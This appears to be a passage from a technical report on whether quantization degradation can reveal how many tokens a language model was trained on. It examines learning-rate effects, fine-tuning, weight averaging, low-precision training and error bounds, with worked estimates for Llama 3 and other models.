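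In many networks, sharpness increases during training until it reaches a ceiling. In an appendix they label speculative, Kumar and colleagues suggested that language models might take a very long time to reach it, so their sensitivity would keep growing with tokens per parameter. The flat trace during the constant phase is evidence against this, at least up to about 600 tokens per parameter in a model of that size.

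If curvature depends mainly on the learning rate near the end of training, quantization degradation is evidence about the learning rate schedule and only indirectly about the token count.

### More information in each weight

Kumar and colleagues argue in their main text that a model trained on more data compresses more information into its weights, so disturbing those weights does more harm. Ouyang and colleagues make a similar argument about precision. Early in training, successive gradients mostly agree, and coarse weights can follow them. Later, the gradients are small on average and vary a lot, and the model improves through fine adjustments that need more digits. If so, a model that loses nothing at low precision has not yet used its extra digits.

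The number of weights limits how much a model can store, so the amount each weight has to store should grow with the number of training tokens per weight (D/N), whatever the schedule. This explanation is the most favorable to an inspector trying to estimate how many tokens a model was trained on.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters both normally and as BitNet models, which use only three values for each weight throughout training. The BitNet versions kept up with the normal ones at first and then fell behind, the smaller one earlier. This gives some indirect support to the idea that coarse weights run out of capacity, and sooner in a small model. However, the BitNet recipe uses a higher learning rate, which may have helped the BitNet models early on.

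Neither group measured how much information the weights contained, and other results are hard to reconcile with a simple limit on storage. At 4 bits, Llama 3 8B degraded several times as much with round-to-nearest as with GPTQ, although both versions had almost the same amount of storage. Most of the damage from round-to-nearest therefore came from a poor choice of rounded values, not from a lack of storage. Models that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained on the same 100 billion tokens also degraded by different amounts depending on the peak learning rate, even when they reached a similar loss and so had presumably learned about as much from the text. Storage may still set a minimum degradation that no quantizer can avoid, but the degradation from ordinary quantizers at 3 or 4 bits may be well above that minimum.

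### Later features built on earlier ones

Kumar and colleagues' appendix also suggests that networks learn hierarchically, reusing early features to build later ones. Researchers have demonstrated this for "staircase" functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each input is 1 or −1. A network learns the first term, uses it to learn the second, and uses that to learn the third. Now suppose that rounding introduces a relative error of δ into the feature for x₁. After the network has learned only the first term, the mean squared error is δ². Once it has learned all three, the same error passes into each of them, and the total is 3δ². The early feature has not become any less accurate, but more of the output now depends on it.

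If language models learn this way, longer training would increase degradation even at a constant learning rate. The evidence comes from small artificial problems, and no one has traced such a chain of features in an overtrained language model. The amount of reuse would also depend on the data. A model trained on many tokens of repetitive text might build fewer new features than one trained on fewer tokens of varied text, in which case an inspector would underestimate its token count.

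Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, prove a related result for a very simple network, consisting of two d × d matrices whose product has to match a target matrix. Such a network learns the target's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σ is the strength of a feature, learning it removes σ² from the loss. It also gives random noise in the weights something new to damage. With independent noise of variance γ² in every weight, the expected damage grows by 2dγ²σ, so the net change in the noisy network's loss is

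(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1 in damage, so the noisy network improves. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the noisy network gets worse. The damage grows with every feature learned, and the proof doesn't involve a learning-rate schedule, so it shows that longer training *can* cause sensitivity by itself. But the growth slows as the remaining features get weaker, and it stops when the network has learned them all. The result doesn't imply a square-root law or any other fixed relationship between damage and the number of tokens.

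### Random noise instead of rounding

Springer and colleagues also tested how sensitive language models are to noise. They trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, or about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model. After training, they added random Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to their spread before training, and measured perplexity on the same kind of text.

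For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. The rise in loss must have grown too, because the original perplexity fell with more training, and an equal rise from a lower perplexity is a larger rise in nats. As training got longer, the noisy models' perplexity first fell and then increased, and the increase began earlier when the noise was stronger.

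Unlike quantization error, the noise in this test is the same size for every model, so outlier weights cannot enlarge it. Longer training must have made the loss itself more sensitive to changes in the weights.

It is less clear whether the tokens were responsible. Springer and colleagues removed one confound, the different learning rates of checkpoints from a single run, by training a separate model for each token count and lowering its rate to zero. But they used a cosine schedule, so, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the longer runs also spent more tokens at a low learning rate. The rate was below a tenth of its peak for 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest runs and about 26 billion in the longest. A better test would add the same noise to models that share a constant-rate run and differ only in when the decay starts.

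Springer and colleagues found a similar trend when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate, and conjectured that growing sensitivity is universal. This conjecture goes beyond the evidence, because degradation changed little in the constant-rate experiments. An inspector can still use the noise test as a second measurement. If a model degrades badly under rounding but tolerates noise of ordinary size, it probably has outlier weights, and its degradation should not count as evidence of long training.

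### Ever smaller weight updates

Ouyang and colleagues gave another reason why long training might make a model more sensitive to rounding. They compared sampled weights in neighboring Pythia checkpoints. Early in training the weights changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next, but late in training they often changed only in the third or fourth decimal place. They argued that an early model has had to work despite large changes in its weights, so it should tolerate rounding, whereas rounding moves a late model's weights well outside the narrow range they have recently occupied.

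The observation fits the learning-rate explanation better than the token explanation. Optimizers such as AdamW divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the size of the updates depends mostly on the learning rate. Pythia's learning rate was falling, so we would expect smaller changes between checkpoints. If the size of recent updates determines robustness, a model trained at a constant learning rate should stay robust however many tokens it sees. SmolLM3 stayed fairly robust for most of the 10 trillion tokens it saw before its learning rate decayed.

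Plots by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest a connection between tolerating the movements of training and tolerating rounding, even though rounding moves the weights in other directions. In all four models, the loss had a similar shape towards the quantized weights and towards the earlier checkpoint, so a valley that was narrow in one direction was also narrow in the other.

### Later layers cancel part of the error

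Through these mechanisms, training makes models more fragile, but pretraining also makes them more robust to rounding. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with randomly initialized versions of the same network. Rounding disturbed the weights by the same proportion in both. But by the last layer, the resulting error in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, was 5.5 times larger in the random versions, or 6.7 times larger relative to the hidden states themselves.

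The difference comes from how errors combine. Each of the model's 64 blocks adds an update to the hidden state it receives. In the quantized model, the hidden state arrives with an error e from earlier blocks, and the update contains a further error u. The squared length of the combined error is

‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2⟨e, u⟩.

The last term is zero if the two errors are at right angles and negative if they partly oppose each other. For example, errors of length 4 and 3 combine to a length of 5 at right angles, but only 3.6 at an angle of 120 degrees. The last term was almost zero in the random network but negative in most blocks of the trained network, where it canceled about half of the squared error that the updates added over the first 48 blocks.

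Chen and colleagues tested how much this cancellation matters by disrupting it in blocks 17 to 48. When they kept the size of each new error but removed the part that opposed the existing one, the final relative error was 2.9 times as large. Reversing the direction of the opposing errors made it 8.4 times as large. Almost all the cancellation came from how blocks responded to an error in their input, not from the rounding of their own weights.

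The final layer also reduces the effect of rounding. Rounding turned the last hidden state by about 12.5 degrees on average. But the model scores each token by comparing this state with a vector for that token, and the angle to a typical token's vector changed by only 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation has little effect on the angle to any one vector.

Cancellation was nearly absent at the start of training and stronger in later checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and two Pythia models. Degradation can still grow during training because it depends on both how much error reaches the output and how sensitive the loss is to that error. An untrained network has large hidden errors, but they can do little damage because its predictions are already no better than chance. As the network learns, cancellation reduces the error that reaches the output, but the loss becomes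 more sensitive to the error that remains.

That balance complicates estimating token counts. If cancellation keeps improving for longer in some architectures than in others, two models with the same number of tokens per parameter could degrade by different amounts, or degradation could stop growing even as training continued. Chen and colleagues did not vary the learning rate or train models to different token counts, so it is unknown how cancellation changes in heavily overtrained models.

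Cancellation also fails at a few positions in a text. Chen and colleagues left out about 0.3 percent of positions, where the size of the quantized model's hidden state had moved far from the original. Including them reduced the average share of error canceled across several models from 50 to 30 percent. A text's average loss includes such positions, and their number may vary between texts. When quantized, Qwen3-32B's loss rose by 0.019 nats on web pages and 0.040 on worked mathematics problems. Hidden error grew faster on mathematics, and Chen and colleagues traced much of this difference to the later blocks, where the updates were larger relative to the hidden state. The choice of text therefore roughly doubled the degradation, even with the same weights and quantizer. Under a square-root law, a doubling would correspond to four times as many training tokens.

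## Does the signal survive fine-tuning, weight averaging and low-precision training?

The scaling laws describe models at the end of pretraining, but developers usually put a model through several more stages of training before releasing it. They may also average several sets of weights, or train in low precision so that the model learns to tolerate rounding. These steps can change how much quantization degrades the model while adding few or no training tokens.

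### SmolLM3 after pretraining

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each training stage that followed its pretraining on 11 trillion tokens. They measured its loss on web text and its benchmark accuracy.

| Stage | Purpose | Degradation at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-context training | Handling longer inputs | Falls |
| Mid-training | General reasoning | Rises sharply |
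| Supervised fine-tuning | Skills in particular domains | Falls |
| Anchored preference optimization | Preferring better answers to worse ones | Falls |
| Merging (the released model) | Averaging two sets of weights | Lower than in either component |

The merged model takes 90 percent of each weight from the preference-trained model and 10 percent from a mid-training checkpoint. Mixing in a little of that checkpoint made the model more robust, even though mid-training had made it much more fragile.

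The token count only rises from stage to stage, so it cannot explain why degradation falls, rises and falls again. The increase in tokens is also too small to explain the changes. If the later stages together added 5 percent to SmolLM3's tokens, degradation would rise by about 2.5 percent under a square-root law.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not isolate the causes. Each stage brings new data and usually its own learning-rate schedule, and either could matter. The test text may matter too, since a model that has just trained on reasoning problems has moved away from ordinary web pages. An inspector would need to know the net effect of all the stages, which is hard to predict from SmolLM3 because other developers choose different stages and run them for different lengths of time. It is safer to measure the base model if the developer also publishes it, although base models have often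 already been through long-context training or mid-training.

### Weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves in place

Some effects of pretraining survive fine-tuning almost unchanged. Qin tested Synthia and Calme 2.2, two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 3 70B. Both lost accuracy when quantized to 8 bits with one scale per row, as Llama 3 70B did. Meta's own chat versions and Llama 3.1 70B have the same weakness. In the matrix Qin examined, the largest weight is 92.5 in Llama 3.1 70B and 93 in Llama 3 70B. Qin's explanation is that fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little.

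A rough calculation supports this. *LLMC*, a 2024 paper about a toolkit for compressing language models, describes a typical light fine-tuning run with one pass through about 66,000 instructions at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. An optimizer such as AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With two instructions per step, the run would have 33,000 steps. Even a weight that moved in the same direction every time would move only about 0.07 in total. A weight of 93 would still be about 93, and the other weights in its row would still round to zero.

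The changes in SmolLM3 are of a different kind. Degradation is roughly proportional to the squared rounding step times the curvature. Replacing a largest weight of 0.05 with one of 93 makes the step about 1,900 times larger, and no ordinary change in curvature could offset that. In a model without such outliers, the steps are small and fine-tuning hardly changes them. But a 20 percent change in curvature changes the degradation by 20 percent, which under a square-root law has the same effect as changing the token count by about 40 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve a large defect and still shift the smaller differences an inspector would need to measure.

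Inherited outliers could also help an inspector identify which model a developer started from. If a developer claimed to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, but it had the same giant weights at the same positions as Llama 3 70B, that would suggest it was derived from that model.

### Degradation before and after fine-tuning

*LLMC* (2024) also tests the effect of fine-tuning directly. It takes Llama 3 8B from before and after the run described above, quantizes both versions to 4 bits, and tests them on HumanEval-X, a set of coding problems in five programming languages.

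| Test | Quantizer | Original model, accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Fine-tuned model, accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Round-to-nearest | 23.8 → 19.5 | 4.3 | 49.4 → 42.1 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval | AWQ | 23.8 → 21.3 | 2.4 | 49.4 → 46.3 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval-X | Round-to-nearest | 32.8 → 26.5 | 6.3 | 41.6 → 36.1 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval-X | AWQ | 32.8 → 26.8 | 6.0 | 41.6 → 39.3 | 2.3 |

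The paper concludes that quantization hurts the fine-tuned model more, but its experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning increases or reduces the damage. The fine-tuned model lost more points on HumanEval but not on HumanEval-X, and it lost a smaller share of its original score in all four comparisons. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two models' AWQ drops on it differ by one problem.

In other comparisons of base and chat models, the chat versions usually lose less accuracy when quantized. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), rounding to 2 bits lowered average accuracy on ten tasks by 10.2 points for Mistral 7B and 7.5 points for its instruction-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the drops were 8.2 and 6.9 points. According to the paper, these comparisons do not estimate a general effect of instruction tuning. *Quantization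 Meets dLLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. At 3 bits, the instruction-tuned version lost about 5 percent on mathematics and code, while the base version lost as much as 10 percent.

Fine-tuning gives only limited protection against quantization damage. In experiments with the original Llama models, *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (2023) found that fine-tuning before GPTQ could not make up for the loss in performance on complex tasks at 2 bits.

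These results are all about accuracy, but an inspector would measure loss, which fine-tuning changes before any rounding takes place. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a perplexity on web text of 19.9 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 25.6 for the chat version. The difference is 0.25 nats, several times the 0.02 to 0.09 nats that 4-bit GPTQ added to the base model's loss. An inspector must therefore compare a quantized chat model with the same chat model at 16 bits, because using the base model as the reference would count the effect of fine-tuning as damage from rounding.

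Many developers publish both the base and chat versions of a model, so researchers could quantize many of these pairs in the same way and measure, with little compute, how fine-tuning changes the resulting increase in loss. If the increase were consistently, say, 20 percent smaller for chat versions than for their base models, an inspector could correct for it. If the ratio varied widely, fine-tuning would add an error that no correction could remove.

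### Averaging several runs

The merged SmolLM3 is one example of a more general effect. For the last phase of pretraining, OLMo 2's developers made several copies of each 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter model, trained each copy on high-quality data in a different order, and averaged the weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, when quantized to 3 bits, the averaged model degraded less than any of the individual copies.

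Averaging also makes the token count ambiguous. Suppose a developer trains a model on 4 trillion tokens, then trains three copies on another 50 billion tokens each before averaging them. Each copy has been trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, but the developer has processed 4.15 trillion in total. The gap is small because the copies share most of their training, and it would be larger if they separated earlier.

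A developer can also average checkpoints from a single run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did this with the constant-learning-rate run of their 160-million-parameter model, saving the weights every 500 steps and averaging the last five checkpoints, which span about 1 billion tokens. Before quantization, the average had a lower loss than the individual checkpoints but a higher loss than versions whose learning rate had decayed. At 3 bits, it had a lower loss than all the decayed versions. The average therefore degraded less than the decayed versions, even if they had seen the same number of tokens.

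A simple model helps explain this. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around the bottom of a valley in the loss. If five checkpoints are scattered independently around the bottom, their average has a fifth of a single checkpoint's expected squared distance from it, and the loss above the minimum falls in proportion. Learning-rate decay also brings the weights closer to the bottom, but in a sharper part of the valley. Averaging gives some of the benefit of decay without the extra sharpness. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature and found that averaging led to wider minima, which agrees with this account.

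The evidence from larger models is weaker. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also averaged the public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier 1-billion-parameter model, and found a lower loss both before and after 4-bit quantization. Since both losses fell, the gap between them may not have narrowed. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), averaging the last few checkpoints of a 0.5-billion-parameter model reduced degradation by up to 10 percent with round-to-nearest and up to 2 percent with GPTQ. The benefit may have been small because those checkpoints came from the decay phase, when the model may already have moved into a sharper region.

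If weight averaging reduces quantization degradation by 10 percent, an inspector who doesn't know about it would underestimate the token count by about 19 percent under a square-root law. A 2 percent reduction would lead to an underestimate of about 4 percent. Both errors are tolerable, but the reduction may be much larger when averaging replaces learning-rate decay altogether, and an inspector can't tell from the released weights whether the developer used averaging or decay.

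### Training in low precision

Low-precision training threatens the method more because such training is often designed to make rounding harmless. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the optimizer updates a more precise copy. Other forms of low-precision training also round the activations, and sometimes the gradients, to save computation.

Kumar and colleagues extended their law to models trained this way. For a model that used P_train bits for its weights in training and P_post bits afterwards, the degradation is

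δ = C_T × (D^γD / N_eff^γN) × e^(−P_post/γ) × [1 − e^(−C(P_train − P_post))].

The factor in square brackets is new, and C is another fitted constant. When the two bit widths are equal, the factor is zero, so the formula gives no degradation at any token count. This is true by construction, because Kumar and colleagues defined the degradation as zero in that case. In their measurements, degradation rises quickly as soon as the two precisions differ.

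They illustrate the formula with C = 1. For rounding to 3 bits, this gives a factor of 0.99 for a model trained with 8-bit weights, 0.86 for 5-bit weights and 0.63 for 4-bit weights. An inspector who mistook a 4-bit training run for a 16-bit one would therefore measure 63 percent of the expected degradation and, under a square-root law, estimate about 40 percent of the true token count.

Low-precision training also has a second effect, which increases degradation. Coarse weights can represent less, so the effective number of parameters, N_eff, is smaller than N. For the same number of tokens, halving N_eff raises degradation by 27 percent. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the protective effect was usually larger, so models trained in lower precision usually degraded less overall. The extended law fits more than 1,000 measurements from 465 training runs with an R² of 0.90, compared with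 0.97 for the original law.

Even if rounding such a model again does no damage, training it at 4 bits still has a cost. Its loss is higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained at 16 bits. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* models this gap using 268 training runs, with 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens in the main set:

gap = k × D^γD × (log₂ G)^γG / N^γN,

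where G is the number of values that share a scale. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, γD is 0.161. Going from 10 to 100 billion tokens increased the gap by an average of 43 percent, while Kumar and colleagues' law for post-training quantization predicts that degradation would more than triple. With 4-bit activations as well, the gap rose by only 22 percent.

So the number of training tokens still affects the gap, but only weakly. If γD is 0.161, a 10 percent error in measuring the gap changes the estimated token count by about 80 percent, compared with about 20 percent for post-training quantization. However, in the paper's test of a 145-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, an eightfold change in the learning rate barely affected the gap. The learning rate may therefore confuse the estimate less here than it does after ordinary training.

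Researchers disagree about whether the gap grows with the number of training tokens. The law in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats low precision purely as a loss of effective parameters, so its predicted gap does not depend on token count. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* compared laws that leave out tokens with its own, which includes them. For 4-bit weights, the laws without tokens mispredicted the gap by 19.3 percent on average, even when fitted separately for each group size, compared with 5.2 percent for the law with tokens.

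Kim and colleagues add a penalty that depends on neither model size nor token count. They illustrate it with a single weight whose best value is ¼ but which must round to a whole number. The rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 however long training continues, so its average loss stays higher than if it remained at 0. Their law predicted the losses of larger and longer 4-bit runs better than an earlier law without this penalty, but they did not test it against the law in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*.

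An inspector could not measure the gap anyway, because doing so requires a second model trained at 16 bits on the same data. Switching off the rounding in the finished model is not a substitute. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* notes that this does not restore the performance of a normally trained model and may reduce accuracy, because the weights have adapted to the rounding.

Developers can train in higher precision and add a phase of quantization-aware training only at the end. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the best share of training to devote to this phase grows with the total number of tokens. If developers follow that advice, the models trained on the most tokens will also be the best protected against rounding, which could flatten or even reverse the relationship between token count and degradation that an inspector relies on.

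The extra phase can be very short. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 70 million tokens of quantization-aware training were enough to match 16-bit fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a modern pretraining run. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, then trained it further with 4-bit weights, activations and stored attention values. It scored 65.9 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65.5 percent for 16-bit fine-tuning alone and 56.8 percent for the original model. These scores measure accuracy, so some rise in loss may remain. In the Apertus work, a related method that trains the quantized model to imitate the original still left base models with a loss 0.1 to 0.2 nats higher.

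A developer who wanted to make long training harder to detect could also lower the degradation deliberately.

### Models released only in 4-bit form

Some developers now publish only low-precision weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, with 4-bit integer weights in its expert layers after quantization-aware training. An inspector has no public 16-bit version of such models to compare with, and the developer may not have a meaningful one either.

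An inspector could treat the released weights as the original and round them again, but this changes nothing if the format and scales are the same, and rounding to a different 4-bit format can do damage that has little to do with training. In MXFP4, for example, a positive weight can be 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times its block's scale. If the largest weight in a group is 6, a 4-bit integer quantizer of the kind described in the first section uses steps of 6/7, or about 0.86. The values 0.5 and 1 then both become 0.86, while 1.5 and 2 both become 1.71.

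Rounding to 3 or 2 bits would do more damage and might bring back some of the signal, but the inspector would need a new curve, fitted to models with known token counts that were released in the same format, and few such models exist. An 8-bit release, such as the V3 weights DeepSeek published in December 2024, is much less of a problem. By the illustrative formula above, 8-bit training would reduce the degradation at 3 bits by less than 1 percent.

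## How accurately can a token count be calculated from measured degradation?

Ouyang and colleagues proposed using quantization degradation to judge how fully a model has been trained, as an alternative to checking whether its loss has stopped falling. They also wanted researchers to consider a model's training level when evaluating new quantization methods. They did not suggest using degradation to audit a declared token count, which would require an estimate with known error bounds.

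They calculated how many tokens models of four sizes would need to reach degradations between 0.2 and 0.5 nats, but didn't say which level marks a fully trained model. The number of tokens depends heavily on bit width. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach 0.2 nats after 3 billion tokens when quantized to 2 bits, 304 billion at 3 bits and 4.5 trillion at 4 bits.

### Solving the law for the token count

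Ouyang and colleagues' joint law for GPTQ relates the degradation Δ to N, D and the bit width P. Solving it for D gives

D = (Δ × N^0.2261 × P^5.4967 / 0.017)^(1/0.5251).

For a 7-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits with a degradation of 0.2 nats, the expression in brackets is about 4.04 million. Raising that to the outer exponent, 1.904, gives an estimate of 3.8 trillion tokens.

That exponent also magnifies errors. If Δ is 10 percent too high, D comes out 20 percent too high, and if Δ is off by a factor of 2, D is off by a factor of 3.7. The compute estimate is wrong by the same factor as D.

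Degradation Δ rises slowly with the token count D, so an error in measuring Δ becomes a larger error in the calculated D. If much of the rise comes from the learning rate, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue, then for a fixed training recipe the exponent on D is smaller than 0.525 and the error grows even more. With an exponent of 0.25, a factor-of-2 error in Δ would become a factor-of-16 error in D. With an exponent of zero, which is roughly what they found for their 160-million-parameter models, Δ would contain no information about D.

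Errors in the parameter count N have a much smaller effect, because the token count D varies only as N^0.43. Using Llama 3 8B's total parameter count instead of the count without embeddings would raise the estimate by 6 percent. The estimate is far more sensitive to the number of bits per weight P, because D varies as P^10.5. For example, 4-bit GPTQ with groups of 128 weights stores about 4.15 bits per weight once the scales are included, and entering 4.15 instead of 4 would raise the estimate by 47 percent.

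The published formula and the published table also disagree. These are the token counts, in trillions, for 4-bit quantization:

| Parameters | 0.2 nats, table | 0.2 nats, formula | 0.5 nats, table | 0.5 nats, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 | 3.8 | 18 | 22 |
| 70 billion | 17 | 10 | 70 | 59 |
| 405 billion | 48 | 22 | 196 | 125 |

The ACL proceedings version has the same table as Ouyang and colleagues' preprint, with slightly more rounding. The 4-bit column is within about 4 percent of the values given by their fit to the 4-bit results alone. The token counts in the other columns grow at rates that imply exponents on D of about 0.52 at 2 bits and 0.67 at 3 bits. The table therefore seems to come from a separate fit for each bit width.

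The difference between the two fits matters because current models are trained on far more tokens than the fits cover. The Pythia checkpoints stop at 206 billion tokens, and Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, 73 times as many. If a model's degradation is 9.5 times what it was at 206 billion tokens, an exponent of 0.525 gives a count of 15 trillion tokens, while the 4-bit fit's exponent of 0.655 gives 6.4 trillion.

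### A test on Llama 3 8B

Meta disclosed the token count of Llama 3 8B, so the model can serve as a test. Without its input embedding table and its equally large output matrix, it has about 7.0 billion parameters. For 15 trillion tokens and 4 bits, the joint law predicts a degradation of 0.41 nats. In the other direction, the law reduces to

D = 82 trillion × Δ^1.904.

The measurements come from *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study used for the earlier Llama 3 comparisons. The original model's perplexity was 6.1 on WikiText2 and 9.2 on C4. Besides the usual three quantizers, the table includes QuIP and SliM-LLM, which gives more bits to the most important groups of weights.

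| Quantizer at 4 bits | Scale shared by | WikiText2, rise in loss (nats) | Estimated tokens (trillions) | C4, rise in loss (nats) | Estimated tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | whole row | 0.36 | 11 | 0.42 | 16 |
| Round-to-nearest | group of 128 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.38 | 13 |
| AWQ | whole row | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| AWQ | group of 128 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
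| GPTQ | whole row | 0.14 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| GPTQ | group of 128 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| QuIP | whole row | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| SliM-LLM | group of 128 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

For one model at one bit width, the estimates range from 0.05 to 16 trillion tokens, a factor of almost 300. The round-to-nearest estimate is closest to the true 15 trillion, but only by coincidence, because Ouyang and colleagues fitted the law to GPTQ. The GPTQ estimates are too low by a factor of 2.6 to 35. The lowest, 0.4 trillion tokens, implies 2 × 10²² training operations instead of 7.2 × 10²³.

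Using a formula fitted to the same quantizer helps only a little. Ouyang and colleagues' separate 4-bit fits give estimates of 0.8 to 6.5 trillion tokens for GPTQ and 0.2 to 6.5 trillion for AWQ, all of which are still too low.

The two studies measured degradation differently, so this isn't an entirely fair test of the law. Ouyang and colleagues tested on web pages from a collection called RefinedWeb, for which C4 is the closest substitute. They don't report how many weights shared a scale, a choice that changes the GPTQ estimates about fourfold. The name of a checkpoint Ouyang released, *pythia-12b-deduped-int4-step57000-GPTQ-wikitext2*, suggests that GPTQ used WikiText2 as its sample text, as it did in Huang and colleagues' study. The units of loss match, because Ouyang and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer to count tokens when they calculated the loss of every model. For a model with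 another tokenizer, an inspector would have to convert the loss first.

Some of the spread comes from the reference perplexity. Rounding to 8 bits should hardly change this model's loss, yet Huang and colleagues report a C4 perplexity of 9.2 for the original and 8-bit perplexities of 9.5 for round-to-nearest, 9.4 for GPTQ and 8.9 for AWQ, which is better than the original. They ran each quantizer with its own published code, which may have processed the test text differently. If 8.9 is the right reference for AWQ, the lowest estimate in the table rises from 0.05 to 0.3 trillion tokens. An inspector should measure the original and the quantized model with the same program.

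### Using one known model as a reference

An inspector can avoid the law's constant, 0.017, by comparing the unknown model with one whose token count is public. If both use the same quantizer and test text, the constant and the bit width cancel:

D₁ / D₂ = [(Δ₁ / Δ₂) × (N₁ / N₂)^0.2261]^1.904.

The table applies this to measurements from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 studies. The weights are quantized to 3 bits in groups of 128 unless the table gives another setting.

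| Reference model | Model to estimate | Quantizer and test text | Estimated tokens (trillions) | Actual tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | GPTQ, WikiText2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPTQ, WikiText2 | 9 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | AWQ, WikiText2 | 12 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Round-to-nearest, WikiText2 | 100 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPTQ, Penn Treebank | 9 | 15 |
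| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPTQ, WikiText2 | 150 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPTQ, 4 bits, whole row, WikiText2 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | AWQ, WikiText2 | 200 | 36 |

The best estimates are within a factor of 2 of the true count. With Llama 2 as the reference, the estimate for Llama 3 8B is 9 trillion tokens using GPTQ and 12 trillion using AWQ, or about 6 and 8 trillion after correcting for the different tokenizers. But an inspector couldn't know in advance which estimates to trust. The method also gives a lower estimate for Llama 2 than for the original Llama, which Meta trained on half as many tokens.

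Benchmark scores are no better as a basis for comparison. Llama 3 8B was trained on 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 7B, yet in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, 3-bit AWQ left them with nearly the same share of their original performance, 73.4 percent for Llama 3 8B and 72.6 percent for Llama 2 7B.

### What counts as a training token?

Even a perfect measurement would leave open which number it should match, because developers count tokens in several ways.

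**Repeated data.** A developer may report the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed, which is larger if training repeated some text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compiled figures for many models, handled Pythia and GPT-Neo separately because their developers report tokens processed. Pythia's dataset has about 206 billion tokens, but its training processed about 300 billion. Compute depends on tokens processed, but a repeated token may affect the weights less than a new one. Ouyang and colleagues left out the repeated part of Pythia's training, so their law can't show how repetition changes degradation.

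**Training stages.** According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages, including long-context training. Its developers could reasonably declare 8 trillion or 11.2 trillion, which is 40 percent more, depending on whether they counted the later stages. Post-training added only 0.3 percent to the total (37.5 billion unique tokens), but it can change the degradation considerably.

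**Distillation.** Developers often train a small model (the student) to imitate the output of a larger one (the teacher). The student's token count doesn't include the text that trained the teacher or reflect the compute needed to run the teacher. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher processes every token that its 8-billion-parameter student trains on, the teacher uses 2 × 70 = 140 billion operations per token and the student uses 6 × 8 = 48 billion. Applying the formula 6ND to the student would leave out about three quarters of the compute for the run.

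**Pruning.** A developer can also remove weights from a large model and briefly retrain what remains. Suppose a developer trains a 16-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, cuts it to 8 billion parameters, and trains it on another 0.1 trillion. The small model's token count could be counted as 0.1 or 10.1 trillion. Using the larger number in 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations, half the actual total of 9.6 × 10²³, because the model was twice as large for most of its training.

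A mixture-of-experts model has no single number of tokens per parameter. If a layer sends each token to 2 of its 8 subnetworks, called experts, an average expert processes a quarter of the tokens, while the attention weights process all of them. For a model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones, the estimate of D is 2.7 times as high when calculated from the total count as from the active count. Ouyang and colleagues' data covers only dense models, so it doesn't support either choice.

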